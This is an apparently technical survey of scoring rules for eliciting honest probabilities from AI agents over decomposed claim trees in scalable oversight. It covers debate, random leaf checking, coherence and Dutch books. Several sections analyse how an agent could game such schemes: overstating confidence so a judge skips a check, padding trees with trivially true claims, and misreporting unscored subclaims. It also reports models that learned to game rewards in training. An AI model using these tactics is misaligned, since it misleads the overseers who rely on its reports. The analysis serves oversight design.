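# Eliciting Honest Probabilities over Decomposed Claims in AI Oversight

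## Probability reports, scoring rules and trees of claims

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this as a weaker overseer supervising a stronger system, and lists the usual proposals. Iterated amplification (2018) builds a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. In debate (2018), two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In the recursive form of debate, the models keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly.

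Some versions of this idea also ask an AI how probable each piece is. Whether its answers are useful depends on what it gains by giving them. Since the 1950s, meteorologists, statisticians and economists have looked for ways to pay forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting their honest probabilities. Much of what they found, but not all, applies to AI oversight.

An overseer may want to split a claim because a small part of it can be easier to check than the whole. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine an AI that writes large pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review. A second AI objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to a single library call, then to whether the library version in production matches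 the documentation. A person can look up the version number in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

### Claim trees and a running example

A claim tree splits a main claim into subclaims, and splits those again until it reaches leaves, which are claims a judge can check directly. An agreed rule, called the aggregator, computes whether a claim is true from the truth values of its subclaims. If the rule is AND, the parent claim is true only if every subclaim is. Under a majority vote, "most studies support this drug" can be true even if a few of its subclaims about individual studies are false.

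Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to turn any step-by-step computation into a tree of claims. The claim that the whole run is correct is the AND of two claims, one for each half of the run, and each half splits the same way. A run of 1,024 steps becomes a tree ten levels deep, with single steps as its leaves. A judge who follows one path from top to bottom checks one step instead of 1,024, but will find an error only if the path leads to it.

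Probabilities are more useful than "true" or "false" answers mainly because an AI may have good reason to doubt a piece of work without being able to say where the fault lies. Code reviewers, for example, may struggle to find a bug but can often guess which parts of the code are likely to contain one. Yes-or-no answers lose this information, and the loss grows as the answers are passed up the tree.

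For example, the main claim "this patch is safe to merge" could be the AND of two subclaims, A ("the tests exercise the changed code") and B ("the library call behaves as documented"). An AI agent gives A a probability of 0.9. It gives B a probability of 0.8 if A holds but only 0.5 if A fails, perhaps because an author who skipped the tests also skimmed the documentation. The main claim then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 consists of 0.18 for only A holding, 0.05 for only B holding, and 0.05 for both failing, so the overall probability of B is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. If the overseer had asked for yes or no answers, the agent would have said yes to both A and B, which implies yes to the main claim, and the overseer would not have learned of the 28 per cent chance that the merge is unsafe.

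These numbers are the agent's beliefs, the probabilities it holds. Its reports are the probabilities it states. A set of reports can be coherent, meaning that they fit together as probabilities should, even if every one of them is dishonest, so any link between reports and beliefs has to come from the payoff.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, sets out the order of events in elicitation: the overseer posts a scoring rule, the agent reports, the outcome comes to light, and the agent receives its score. Write q for the belief, p for the report, and S(p,1) and S(p,0) for the score when the claim turns out true or false. Before the outcome is known, the agent expects

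q · S(p,1) + (1 − q) · S(p,0).

The rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state this definition for general probability distributions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant payment is also proper, though not strictly, because it gives the agent no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

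The Brier penalty is the squared gap between report and outcome, (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false, and lower is better. Its expected value rearranges to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The agent cannot change the first term. The second is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. Suppose the judge has confirmed A, and the agent then believes B with probability 0.8. If it reports 0.8, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it reports 1, its loss is 0 if B is true and 1 if B is false, so its expected loss is 0.20.

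The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, ln p or ln(1 − p), and here higher is better. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = q. (The literature uses both sign conventions, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn; most recent work treats scores as penalties.)

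A third scoring rule encourages the agent to exaggerate, though it looks just as reasonable. The agent receives a reward of p if the claim is true and 1 − p if it is false, which is the probability it placed on the actual outcome. The expected reward, (1 − q) + p(2q − 1), is linear in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. An agent with a belief of 0.8 expects 0.68 from reporting honestly and 0.80 from reporting 1.

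| Report, when the belief is 0.8 | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected linear payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

Under the linear payment, the agent reports 1 for any claim it thinks is more likely true than false and 0 for any claim it thinks is more likely false, so the overseer gets the yes-or-no answers that probabilities were meant to replace.

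The table also shows that the Brier penalty is small for reports near the honest one. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.8 lowers the agent's expected score by 0.01, and reporting 0.85 lowers it by a quarter of that. Strict propriety makes the honest report the best one, but it doesn't guarantee a strong incentive to give it. An overseer can multiply every payment by a positive constant without changing which report is best, and may well need to when the stakes are small.

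Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier, who wrote about weather forecasts in 1950, with being the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits I. J. Good with the first proof he accepts, which was for the log score and came shortly after Brier's paper.

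An AI model in training earns no money, so the results about payment have to be restated in terms of training loss. According to Wu, a training procedure that minimises a proper loss over enough examples arrives at the best possible predictor, provided the class of models it searches contains that predictor. This condition matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, when the class doesn't contain the best predictor, different proper rules can rank the imperfect ones differently however much data there is. Suppose claims of some kind are true nine times in ten. A model that always reports 1 has an average Brier penalty of 0.10, which beats the 0.13 of a model that always reports 0.7. Under the log score, the first model's average is minus infinity, so the second wins.

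### Why certainty pays better than doubt

An agent who believes a claim with probability q and reports it honestly expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives as the rule's entropy. The penalty is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8, 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at certainty. Flipping the sign so that higher is better gives the honest score G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. G is convex, meaning that between any two of its points the curve never rises above the straight line joining them.

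Every proper rule has a convex G. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) observes. For a Brier report of 0.8, the line is −0.64 + 0.6q. Under a proper rule, honesty is the best report at every belief, so G equals the highest of these lines at each point, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. The line for 0.8 touches the Brier rule's G at q = 0.8 and runs below it everywhere else.

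Gneiting and Raftery prove the converse as well, so that convexity becomes a recipe. Choose any smooth, strictly convex G, and for a true-or-false claim set

S(p,1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p,0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

The result is strictly proper. Substituting −p(1 − p) gives the negative of the Brier penalty. The linear payment fails the test. Its honest payoff, q² + (1 − q)², is convex, but at 0.8 that curve has slope 1.2, while the line for a report of 0.8 has slope 0.6. The line crosses the curve there instead of being tangent to it, so another report can have a higher expected payoff.

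Convexity means that an agent gains, on average, by knowing more. In the running example, an agent that has not checked A assigns B a probability of 0.77 and expects a penalty of 0.177. If it first finds out whether A is true, its expected penalty will be 0.16 with probability 0.9 and 0.25 with probability 0.1, an average of 0.169. The agent is worse off if A turns out to be false, since B then has a probability of only 0.5, but on average checking A lowers the expected penalty by 0.008. That is a small reward for reading a test suite, and Wu treats designing rules that make effort worthwhile as a separate problem. For a single quantity, the quadratic rule comes within a constant factor of the best rule with bounded payments.

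The same curve gives a lower expected loss on easy claims than on hard ones. An honest agent with these beliefs expects to lose 0.09 on A and about 0.20 on the main claim. If the agent could influence which claims go into the tree, it would have a reason to prefer those it is already sure of.

### Grades of incentive compatibility

A payoff scheme is incentive compatible if honest reporting is in the agent's interest. This definition is enough for one agent and one claim. With several agents, guarantees of honest reporting also depend on what each agent must assume about the others, and they vary considerably in strength.

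Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever the other players do. A strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty dominant for any number of forecasters, as long as each forecaster's score depends only on its own report and the outcome. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, use the term "strategy-proof" only when honesty is a dominant strategy.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Honesty may be only one of several equilibria. If two estimators share a belief of 0.8 in B and earn a point each when their reports match, both reporting 0.8 is an equilibrium, but so is both reporting 1, and the payoff gives them no reason to choose the honest one. A related condition is ex-post incentive compatibility, where honesty is best provided that the others are honest. Ghoneim and Williamson consider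 it unrealistic, because an agent able to act strategically has little reason to assume that its rivals will not. Where players move in turn and learn as they go, the usual notion is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, define it as requiring that at every stage each player's next move maximise its expected payoff, given what it knows by then and the others' strategies.

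In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, choosing the one that gives it the best outcome once a follower has seen it and played a best response. An overseer who posts a scoring rule is the leader in such a game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an approximate version, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount α by deviating, for a debate protocol where one AI decomposes a claim and another estimates the pieces. Their equilibrium theorem is about whether the first AI's answer to the main question is correct. A scheme can produce a correct answer without making every stated probability honest, and the reverse is also possible.

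### What propriety assumes

The theorem behind strictly proper scoring is secure, but it has conditions, and a claim tree puts pressure on each of them.

The agent must care only about its expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) remarks that scoring rules implicitly assume an expected-utility maximiser, and the usual statement of this assumption adds that the agent is risk-neutral, so that a point gained always matters as much as a point lost. If an agent receives one minus the Brier penalty but values payments by their square root, its best report is about 0.74 when it believes 0.8. The condition also fails if the agent has a stake in the decision, such as wanting the patch merged, or a stake in later rounds. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) describes proper rules as only "myopically" incentive compatible, meaning that they secure honesty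 from an agent that considers only the present payment.

The report must not change the outcome it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that affect the outcome, such as public predictions about the stock market, and show that the score-maximising report then generally differs from the forecaster's belief.

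The report also must not affect whether the overseer scores it. If the judge checks B only when the agent reports less than 0.9, and an unchecked claim carries no penalty, an agent with a belief of 0.8 can report 0.95 and avoid the expected loss of 0.16 from an honest report. Judges who check only a few leaves may create this incentive, because the reports are the obvious guide to which leaves to check.

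Finally, someone must observe the outcome. The leaves of the tree make this possible, but a person can get a check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. If the judge's verdict stands in for the truth, a strictly proper rule elicits the agent's probability that the judge will say "true". This equals the agent's probability for the claim only if the agent expects the judge's errors to balance out. Later sections relax these assumptions.

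## Scoring every claim in a tree

Strict propriety is a property of a score for one claim. The simplest way to extend it to a whole tree is to score each claim separately and combine the results. Wu and Hartline, who score written peer reviews point by point in *Elicitation GPT* (2024), call averaging the separate scores a standard approach in theory and practice. Averaging gives the agent an incentive to report honestly on every claim, provided the overseer fixes the claims and their weights beforehand.

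### Adding up the scores

Suppose the tree has n claims. Write qᵢ for the agent's belief in claim i, pᵢ for its report, yᵢ for the outcome (1 or 0), and wᵢ for a positive weight that the overseer fixes before the agent reports. The total score is

T = w₁S(p₁,y₁) + … + wₙS(pₙ,yₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the claims depend on one another. The agent's expected total is therefore a sum of n terms, and the term for claim i depends only on pᵢ and qᵢ. Since S is strictly proper, that term is highest only when pᵢ = qᵢ. Misreporting any claim lowers that claim's term and cannot raise another above its honest value, so the honest set of reports is the unique best one. Under the Brier penalty, misreporting lowers the expected total by the weighted sum of the squared gaps (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

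The total elicits one probability per claim, which leaves out how the claims depend on each other. In the running example, scores on A and B alone elicit 0.9 and 0.77. An agent that thought A and B were independent could make the same two reports, yet it would give the main claim a probability of 0.693 instead of 0.72. To tell these agents apart, the overseer has to ask about the main claim or about B given A as well. (The extra report may contradict the others, a problem of coherence.)

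Strictly proper scores for a set of expected values, including probabilities, can be built from convex functions of all the reports together, a wider family than sums. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) proves, under mild conditions, that sums are the only option for a set of quantiles, such as medians. Some ways of combining scores, however, lose strictness. Wu and Hartline also consider scoring only the question on which the agent expects to score highest, a scheme designed to reward effort. If the agent reports 0.9 on A under a quadratic score, any report on B between 0.1 and 0.9 would then give it the same score.

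If the overseer scores only the main claim, the subclaim reports don't affect the payoff, so the agent has no reason to make them honest. Computing the main probability from the subclaims doesn't solve this. Suppose the overseer multiplies the reports for A and for B given A, and scores the product. The agent's expected score is highest when the product is 0.72. Honest reports of 0.9 and 0.8 give that product, but so do reports of 1 and 0.72. A judge who believed the second pair would always look for the fault in the library call, although A fails in 10 of every 28 unsafe cases.

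Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution. They had no labels for the steps, so they based the training objective on the final outcome alone. The step-level confidence was still useful. When the model flagged doubtful steps, the ratio of correct to incorrect claims rose by 0.183 on a log scale, against 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can presumably learn which kinds of step go with wrong answers by training on many varied problems, but this doesn't give an agent facing a single tree a reason to report each step honestly.

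### The chain rule of the log score

The probability of A and B together is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A).

In the running example, ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.1054 − 0.2231 = −0.3285, which is ln 0.72. If the overseer asked about B first instead, the agent would report 0.77 for B and 0.72/0.77 ≈ 0.935 for A given B. The table compares the scores when both claims turn out true.

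| What the overseer asks | Honest reports | Log score | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B given A | 0.9 and 0.8 | −0.1054 − 0.2231 = −0.3285 | 0.010 + 0.040 = 0.050 |
| B, then A given B | 0.77 and 0.935 | −0.2614 − 0.0671 = −0.3285 | 0.053 + 0.004 = 0.057 |
| "A and B" as one claim | 0.72 | −0.3285 | 0.078 |

The log score is the same in every row because both orders multiply out to the same joint probability. This holds for any number of claims, and for false claims too if the product uses the probabilities of their negations. The Brier penalty gives three different totals for the same beliefs and the same facts. Averaged over all outcomes, with B scored whether or not A holds, the honest agent expects to lose 0.259 if the overseer starts with A and 0.263 if the overseer starts with B. This small gap gives an agent that can choose the order a reason to start with A.

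The essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* derives the log score from this requirement. Suppose a forecaster gives a light a 60 per cent chance of flashing green, and then a 25 per cent chance of flashing blue if green came first. These two predictions should earn the same total score as a single prediction of 15 per cent for the sequence, and the essay concludes that only a logarithm achieves this. The derivation assumes that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. McCutcheon shows in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that, with three or more possible outcomes, this assumption and propriety alone imply the log score.

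The argument is short if the score is a smooth function f of that probability. At the honest report, moving a little probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 must leave the expected score unchanged, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). This has to hold for all beliefs, so x·f′(x) must be constant, and f must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon credits this version to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and proves the result without assuming smoothness.

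He also describes how the other rules can score two people differently because of their forecasts for something that never happened. For example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks a six has a one in three chance if the die is rolled, while Beatrice thinks it has a one in two chance. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. If the Brier penalty adds up squared errors over the three possible results (heads, tails with a six, tails without a six), Amy's penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Under the log score they do equally well. Their Brier penalties are also equal if the overseer scores the coin first and the die only after tails, so scoring a tree branch by branch avoids the problem under either rule.

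The log score is useful when different people or models know about different parts of a tree. In a market scoring rule, a forecaster who replaces the standing report receives the new report's score minus the old one's. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves that with at least three possible outcomes, only the logarithmic version lets someone bet on B given A without changing the probability of A. An expert on the library could therefore revise one branch without changing an estimate about the tests. Hanson also shows that a sponsor need not pay more to ask about every combination of claims than to ask about each claim separately. If a sponsor starts with the probabilities in the running example and the forecasters end up certain, the expected payment is 0.845 for all combinations of A and B, and 0.864 for the two claims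 separately.

Order matters again if the judge stops at the first false claim, which is enough to make an AND false. The agent's expected log loss is then 0.775 if the judge starts with A and 0.724 if the judge starts with B, because the two orders leave different facts unchecked. The chain rule makes the total loss independent of order only when the judge scores the same facts in either order.

Critics of the log score usually object to its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something true. McCutcheon finds this penalty fair, and notes that even for a one-in-a-trillion event the penalty is only about 40 bits. People who train models tend to be more cautious. For example, Wu and colleagues limit stated confidence to a range just short of 0 and 1 in the logarithmic version of their reward. The chain rule then fails for reports outside that range.

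### Branches the judge rarely reaches

A conditional report needs a score only when its condition holds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, define the loss this way: the forecaster pays for a probability of A given B if B occurs, and pays nothing otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability of B times the expected loss once B has occurred. If the judge reaches a branch with probability r, misreporting a claim there costs

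r · (p − q)²

in expected Brier penalty. Honesty is still the best report for any r above zero, but the incentive shrinks in proportion to r.

Suppose the judge reaches a branch 2 per cent of the time. If an agent believes a claim there with probability 0.5 but reports 0.8, the misreport adds 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018 to its expected penalty. On a claim that the judge always reaches, a misreport of about 0.04 would add as much. The added penalty is even smaller in deep trees. If each of ten conditions on a path holds half the time, the judge reaches the end once in 1,024 runs, and misreporting by 0.3 there adds less than 0.0001.

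An overseer who wants only the probability of the main claim can tolerate some weak incentives. The error of 0.3 changes the parent's probability by at most 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, so reports with weak incentives also have little effect on claims higher in the tree. Weak incentives matter more if the branch describes the consequences of a rare but serious failure, such as what happens to user data if the library call crashes, because the overseer may then care about the conditional probability itself.

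One solution is to multiply the branch's weight by 50, which brings the expected penalty back to 0.09. The overseer must take the 2 per cent figure from past data or its own estimate, because if it used the agent's report, the agent could shrink the weight by overstating the chance of reaching the branch. An error in the overseer's estimate does less harm. If the true chance is 1 per cent, the incentive is half as strong as intended, but the agent still does best by reporting honestly.

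Sometimes an overseer can find out what would have happened in a branch nobody took. In *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) apply this to economic experiments where a subject chooses an action and then states beliefs. They ask for a forecast under each action the subject might have chosen, score each forecast by squared error, and add the scores. This works because the final state reveals what each action would have led to. An overseer could similarly score forecasts about which test suites a patch would pass by running every suite. It could not always score a forecast of B given that A is false, because if A is true there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

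### Checking leaves at random

A judge with limited time may check only some of the leaves. The overseer can fix a probability cᵢ of checking each leaf i before seeing any reports, then draw the leaves at random with those probabilities. The expected score for leaf i is cᵢ times what it would be under full checking, so cᵢ acts as a weight. The total score is still strictly proper as long as every cᵢ is above zero and the draw doesn't depend on the reports.

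To restore the full expected score, the overseer can divide the score of each checked leaf by cᵢ, its probability of being checked, and count unchecked leaves as zero. If the judge checks one leaf in ten, each checked leaf's score is multiplied by ten. An honest agent with a belief of 0.8 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16 whether the judge checks every leaf or a tenth of them, but checking a tenth raises the variance 14-fold, from 0.058 to 0.806. To estimate the agent's average penalty to within a standard error of 0.01, the overseer needs 576 claims if the judge checks them all and 8,064 if the judge checks a tenth. The second case takes about 806 checks, 40 per cent more than the first.

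High variance also matters to an agent that dislikes risk. Chen and colleagues deal with this by paying a fixed prize with a probability that rises in proportion to the score. Because only two payments are then possible, an agent that wants the prize will maximize its chance of winning it, even if it dislikes risk. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so an overseer who gives some leaves 50 times the usual weight would have to scale the whole score down, which weakens the incentive on all the other leaves.

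### Padding a tree with easy claims

So far the overseer has chosen the questions. A proper scoring rule rewards honest answers to a given set of questions, but it gives an agent no reason to choose useful ones. Suppose the AI picks its own subclaims, and the overseer scores it by the average of 1 − (p − y)². The AI has one subclaim that matters, which it believes with probability 0.5, so an honest report scores 0.75. It then adds nine claims that it knows to be true, such as "the patch is written in Python", and each scores 1. All ten reports are honest, but the added claims raise the average to 9.75/10 = 0.975 without giving the overseer any more useful information about the patch.

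In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove a general version of this for human forecasters who choose which questions to answer. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier penalty of 0.09. An honest forecast of q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is higher than 0.09 whenever q is between 0.1 and 0.9. To keep their average low, the forecaster should skip all such questions, even when they know the exact probability. Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 would raise the average however the question turned out.

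Summing the scores instead of averaging them changes the problem, and how it changes depends on a constant that doesn't affect honesty. The next table shows the honest agent's expected payoff.

| Payoff | One coin-flip claim | With nine certain claims added | With nine more coin-flip claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1 − (p − y)² | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| Sum of 1 − (p − y)² | 0.75 | 9.75 | 7.5 |
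| Sum of −(p − y)² | −0.25 | −0.25 | −2.5 |
| Lowest single 1 − (p − y)² | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A sum of positive scores rewards any claim, even a guess. A sum of penalties doesn't reward padding, but the agent can raise its payoff from −0.25 to zero by omitting the one claim that matters. The log score has the same weakness, since a certain claim adds ln 1 = 0, the same as an omitted claim.

Some training setups for language models leave the choice of claims to the model. *LoVeC* (2025), for instance, prompts a model to write an answer and rate its confidence in each sentence from 0 to 10. The choice of claims can greatly affect scores for factual precision, the share of subclaims in a text that are true. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden can achieve perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and proposes counting only subclaims that are informative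 and unique. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) finds that the same biographies receive different precision scores depending on how they are split into subclaims. An overseer therefore can't fairly compare two agents' average scores if each agent has split the claim in its own way.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes training a model on such a measure. Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 percentage points, but the model also learned to game the reward. When the researchers added a reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the trained model's answers beat the original's in 54.4 per cent of comparisons. When they gave much more weight to detail, the model produced 88 per cent more factual claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7 per cent.

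Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar effect with rewards for individual reasoning steps. When they added up the step rewards, the model learned to produce high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. Valuing a solution by its worst remaining step avoided the early collapse and matched the performance of training on verified final answers in about 30 per cent of the training steps. The last row of the table shows why a minimum discourages padding. But a minimum is a poor way to score probabilities because it isn't a proper scoring rule. If an agent believes each of two independent claims with probability 0.8 and receives only the larger of the two Brier penalties, its expected penalty is 0.256 if it reports honestly and 0.230 if it reports 0.64 for both.

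A better remedy is to take the choice of questions away from the agent. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring a forecast on every question, or using the crowd's median for any question a forecaster skips. Wu and colleagues made a similar change in training. They first let their model decline to answer and penalized errors according to a stated risk threshold. The model's behavior changed little with the threshold, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then required a numerical confidence with every answer, which worked better.

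If the agent must choose the subclaims, the overseer can limit the gain from padding by fixing the weight of each parent claim. Suppose the main claim is also a coin flip and always carries half the weight, while its subclaims share the other half. Adding the nine certain claims then raises the payoff from 0.75 to about 0.86 instead of 0.975. The padding still dilutes the important subclaim within its half, so someone other than the agent should set the subclaims' weights too. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts from a list of desired points whose importance is fixed for each prompt, and finds that an answer can cover them well while still containing a lot of poor material. It therefore combines coverage with the share of the answer's content that is both correct and necessary.

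The overseer can also reward an agent for improving on the overseer's own prior estimate b. Under the Brier penalty, an honest agent's expected improvement is (q − b)², so the agent earns nothing for a claim that the overseer already knew to be true. But it could still earn 0.25 for each obscure fact that the overseer assigns 0.5 by default, even if the fact is irrelevant to the main claim. The scheme therefore needs a check on relevance.

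Finally, one agent can split the claim while another estimates the pieces. The estimator faces a fixed set of questions, so the additive result applies in full. Sempere and Lawsen propose a similar division between people who gather information and people who make forecasts, though their aim is to stop forecasters from hiding what they know. The agent that splits the claim needs a separate reward. Giving it a share of the estimator's average score would encourage padding again, and rewarding it for the estimator's losses would encourage it to add irrelevant coin flips.

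## Coherence between the probabilities in a tree

An overseer who asks about a main claim and its subclaims gets several probabilities about the same facts, and these can be inconsistent. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, call a set of reports coherent if a single probability distribution gives every claim its reported probability. In the running example, the reports of 0.9 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.72 for the main claim are coherent because they all come from one distribution. If the agent raised the main claim to 0.8 and left the others unchanged, no distribution would fit, because the probability that the patch is safe can't exceed the probability that the library call behaves as documented.

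| Constraint | What it requires | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.67 ≤ 0.72 ≤ 0.77 |
| Chain rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.72 = 0.9 × 0.8 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 0.77 = 0.72 + 0.05 |

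Without conditional reports, these constraints can be very loose. If ten subclaims each have probability 0.9, any probability from 0 to 0.9 is coherent for their AND. It is 0 if no two subclaims ever fail together, about 0.35 if they are independent, and 0.9 if they always fail together. For a majority vote over three subclaims at 0.6 each, the coherent range is 0.4 to 0.9. If the agent reports the probability of each subclaim given that all the earlier ones hold, the chain rule leaves only one coherent value for an AND.

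### Sure losses and dominated forecasts

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended coherence in 1937 with an argument about bets. He treated each reported probability as the price at which the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. An agent that reports 0.6 for A and 0.6 for "not A" will pay 1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

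An opponent can exploit violations of the chain rule in the same way. Suppose the agent reports 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B given A, and 0.6 for both. The opponent buys a ticket on "A and B" from the agent for 0.6, then sells the agent a ticket on B for 0.8, with a refund if A fails, and four-fifths of a ticket on A for 0.72. The opponent gains 0.12, the difference between 0.72 and 0.6, whether both claims hold, only A holds, or A fails. By de Finetti's theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a Dutch book exists if and only if the reports are incoherent.

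Betting is a poor way to elicit honest reports, because an agent that expects its opponent to buy tickets on A has a reason to post a price above its probability for A. According to *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014), de Finetti also defined coherence using the Brier penalty. Under this definition, a set of forecasts is coherent if no rival set is sure to have a lower total penalty. He proved that the same forecasts are coherent under both definitions, and recognised that only the Brier version gives the forecaster an incentive to be honest.

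The reports of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total Brier penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether A is true or false, while reports of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of only 0.50 either way. Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the scores, every incoherent set of reports has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every outcome. A coherent set has no alternative that does at least as well in every outcome.

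The proof for the Brier penalty treats the reports as a point with one coordinate per claim. The possible outcomes for A and "not A" are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent reports are all the weighted averages of these, which form the line segment between them. The total penalty is the squared distance from the reports to the outcome that occurs. The nearest point on the segment to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). Moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point lowers the squared distance to every point in the set, including all the possible outcomes, by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.02. The general proof replaces squared distance with a measure suited to the scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) describes later proofs that drop the assumption that scores add up, and shows how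 far the continuity assumption can be weakened.

Coherent reports that dominate an incoherent pair can still be further from the agent's belief about one of the claims. Suppose the agent believes A with probability 0.8 but reports 0.6 for both A and "not A". Changing both reports to 0.5 raises its expected penalty on A from 0.20 to 0.25 and lowers its expected penalty on "not A" from 0.32 to 0.25, so the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50. The honest reports, 0.8 and 0.2, have an expected total of 0.32. Avoiding dominated reports is therefore enough to make the agent coherent, but its incentive to report honestly comes from minimizing the expected penalty.

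### Scored and unscored claims

If the judge scores every claim with a strictly proper rule, the overseer doesn't need a separate reward for coherence. An agent with coherent beliefs expects the best score by reporting them, and an agent with incoherent beliefs can always find other reports that are certain to score better. There is some evidence that training has this effect. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced coherence violations, although the training didn't target them.

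A coherence requirement matters more when some claims go unscored. Suppose the judge has time to check only one leaf per tree, and checks A in half the trees and B in the other half. The judge never confirms that a main claim is true, so the overseer can't score the reports on main claims fairly. The scores on the leaves elicit 0.9 for A and 0.77 for B, so a coherent report on the main claim must be between 0.67 and 0.77. An agent that wants the patch merged could still report 0.77 instead of its belief of 0.72. If the judge also checks B whenever it finds that A holds, the scores elicit 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B given A, and the only coherent report on the main claim is 0.72.

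The overseer can impose the requirement by subtracting a penalty that is zero for coherent reports and positive for all others. If the agent's beliefs are coherent, this penalty doesn't distort the reports on scored claims, because honesty earns the highest expected score and also avoids the penalty. But any set of reports that is honest on the scored claims and coherent overall does equally well. Coherence also doesn't help much if the judge scores only the main claim, since many pairs of subclaim reports multiply to 0.72. Prover-estimator debate, the subject of a later section, has a related reward for consistency between rounds.

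### The cost of checking

The direct way to check coherence is to consider every combination of truth values that the claims allow. Andrews computes the size of the best Dutch book with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, in time polynomial in the number of claims and combinations. But thirty logically unrelated claims have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Other methods can often avoid listing them all, but probably not always. If an agent gives probability 1 to a logical formula, its report is coherent exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. A general test of coherence would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

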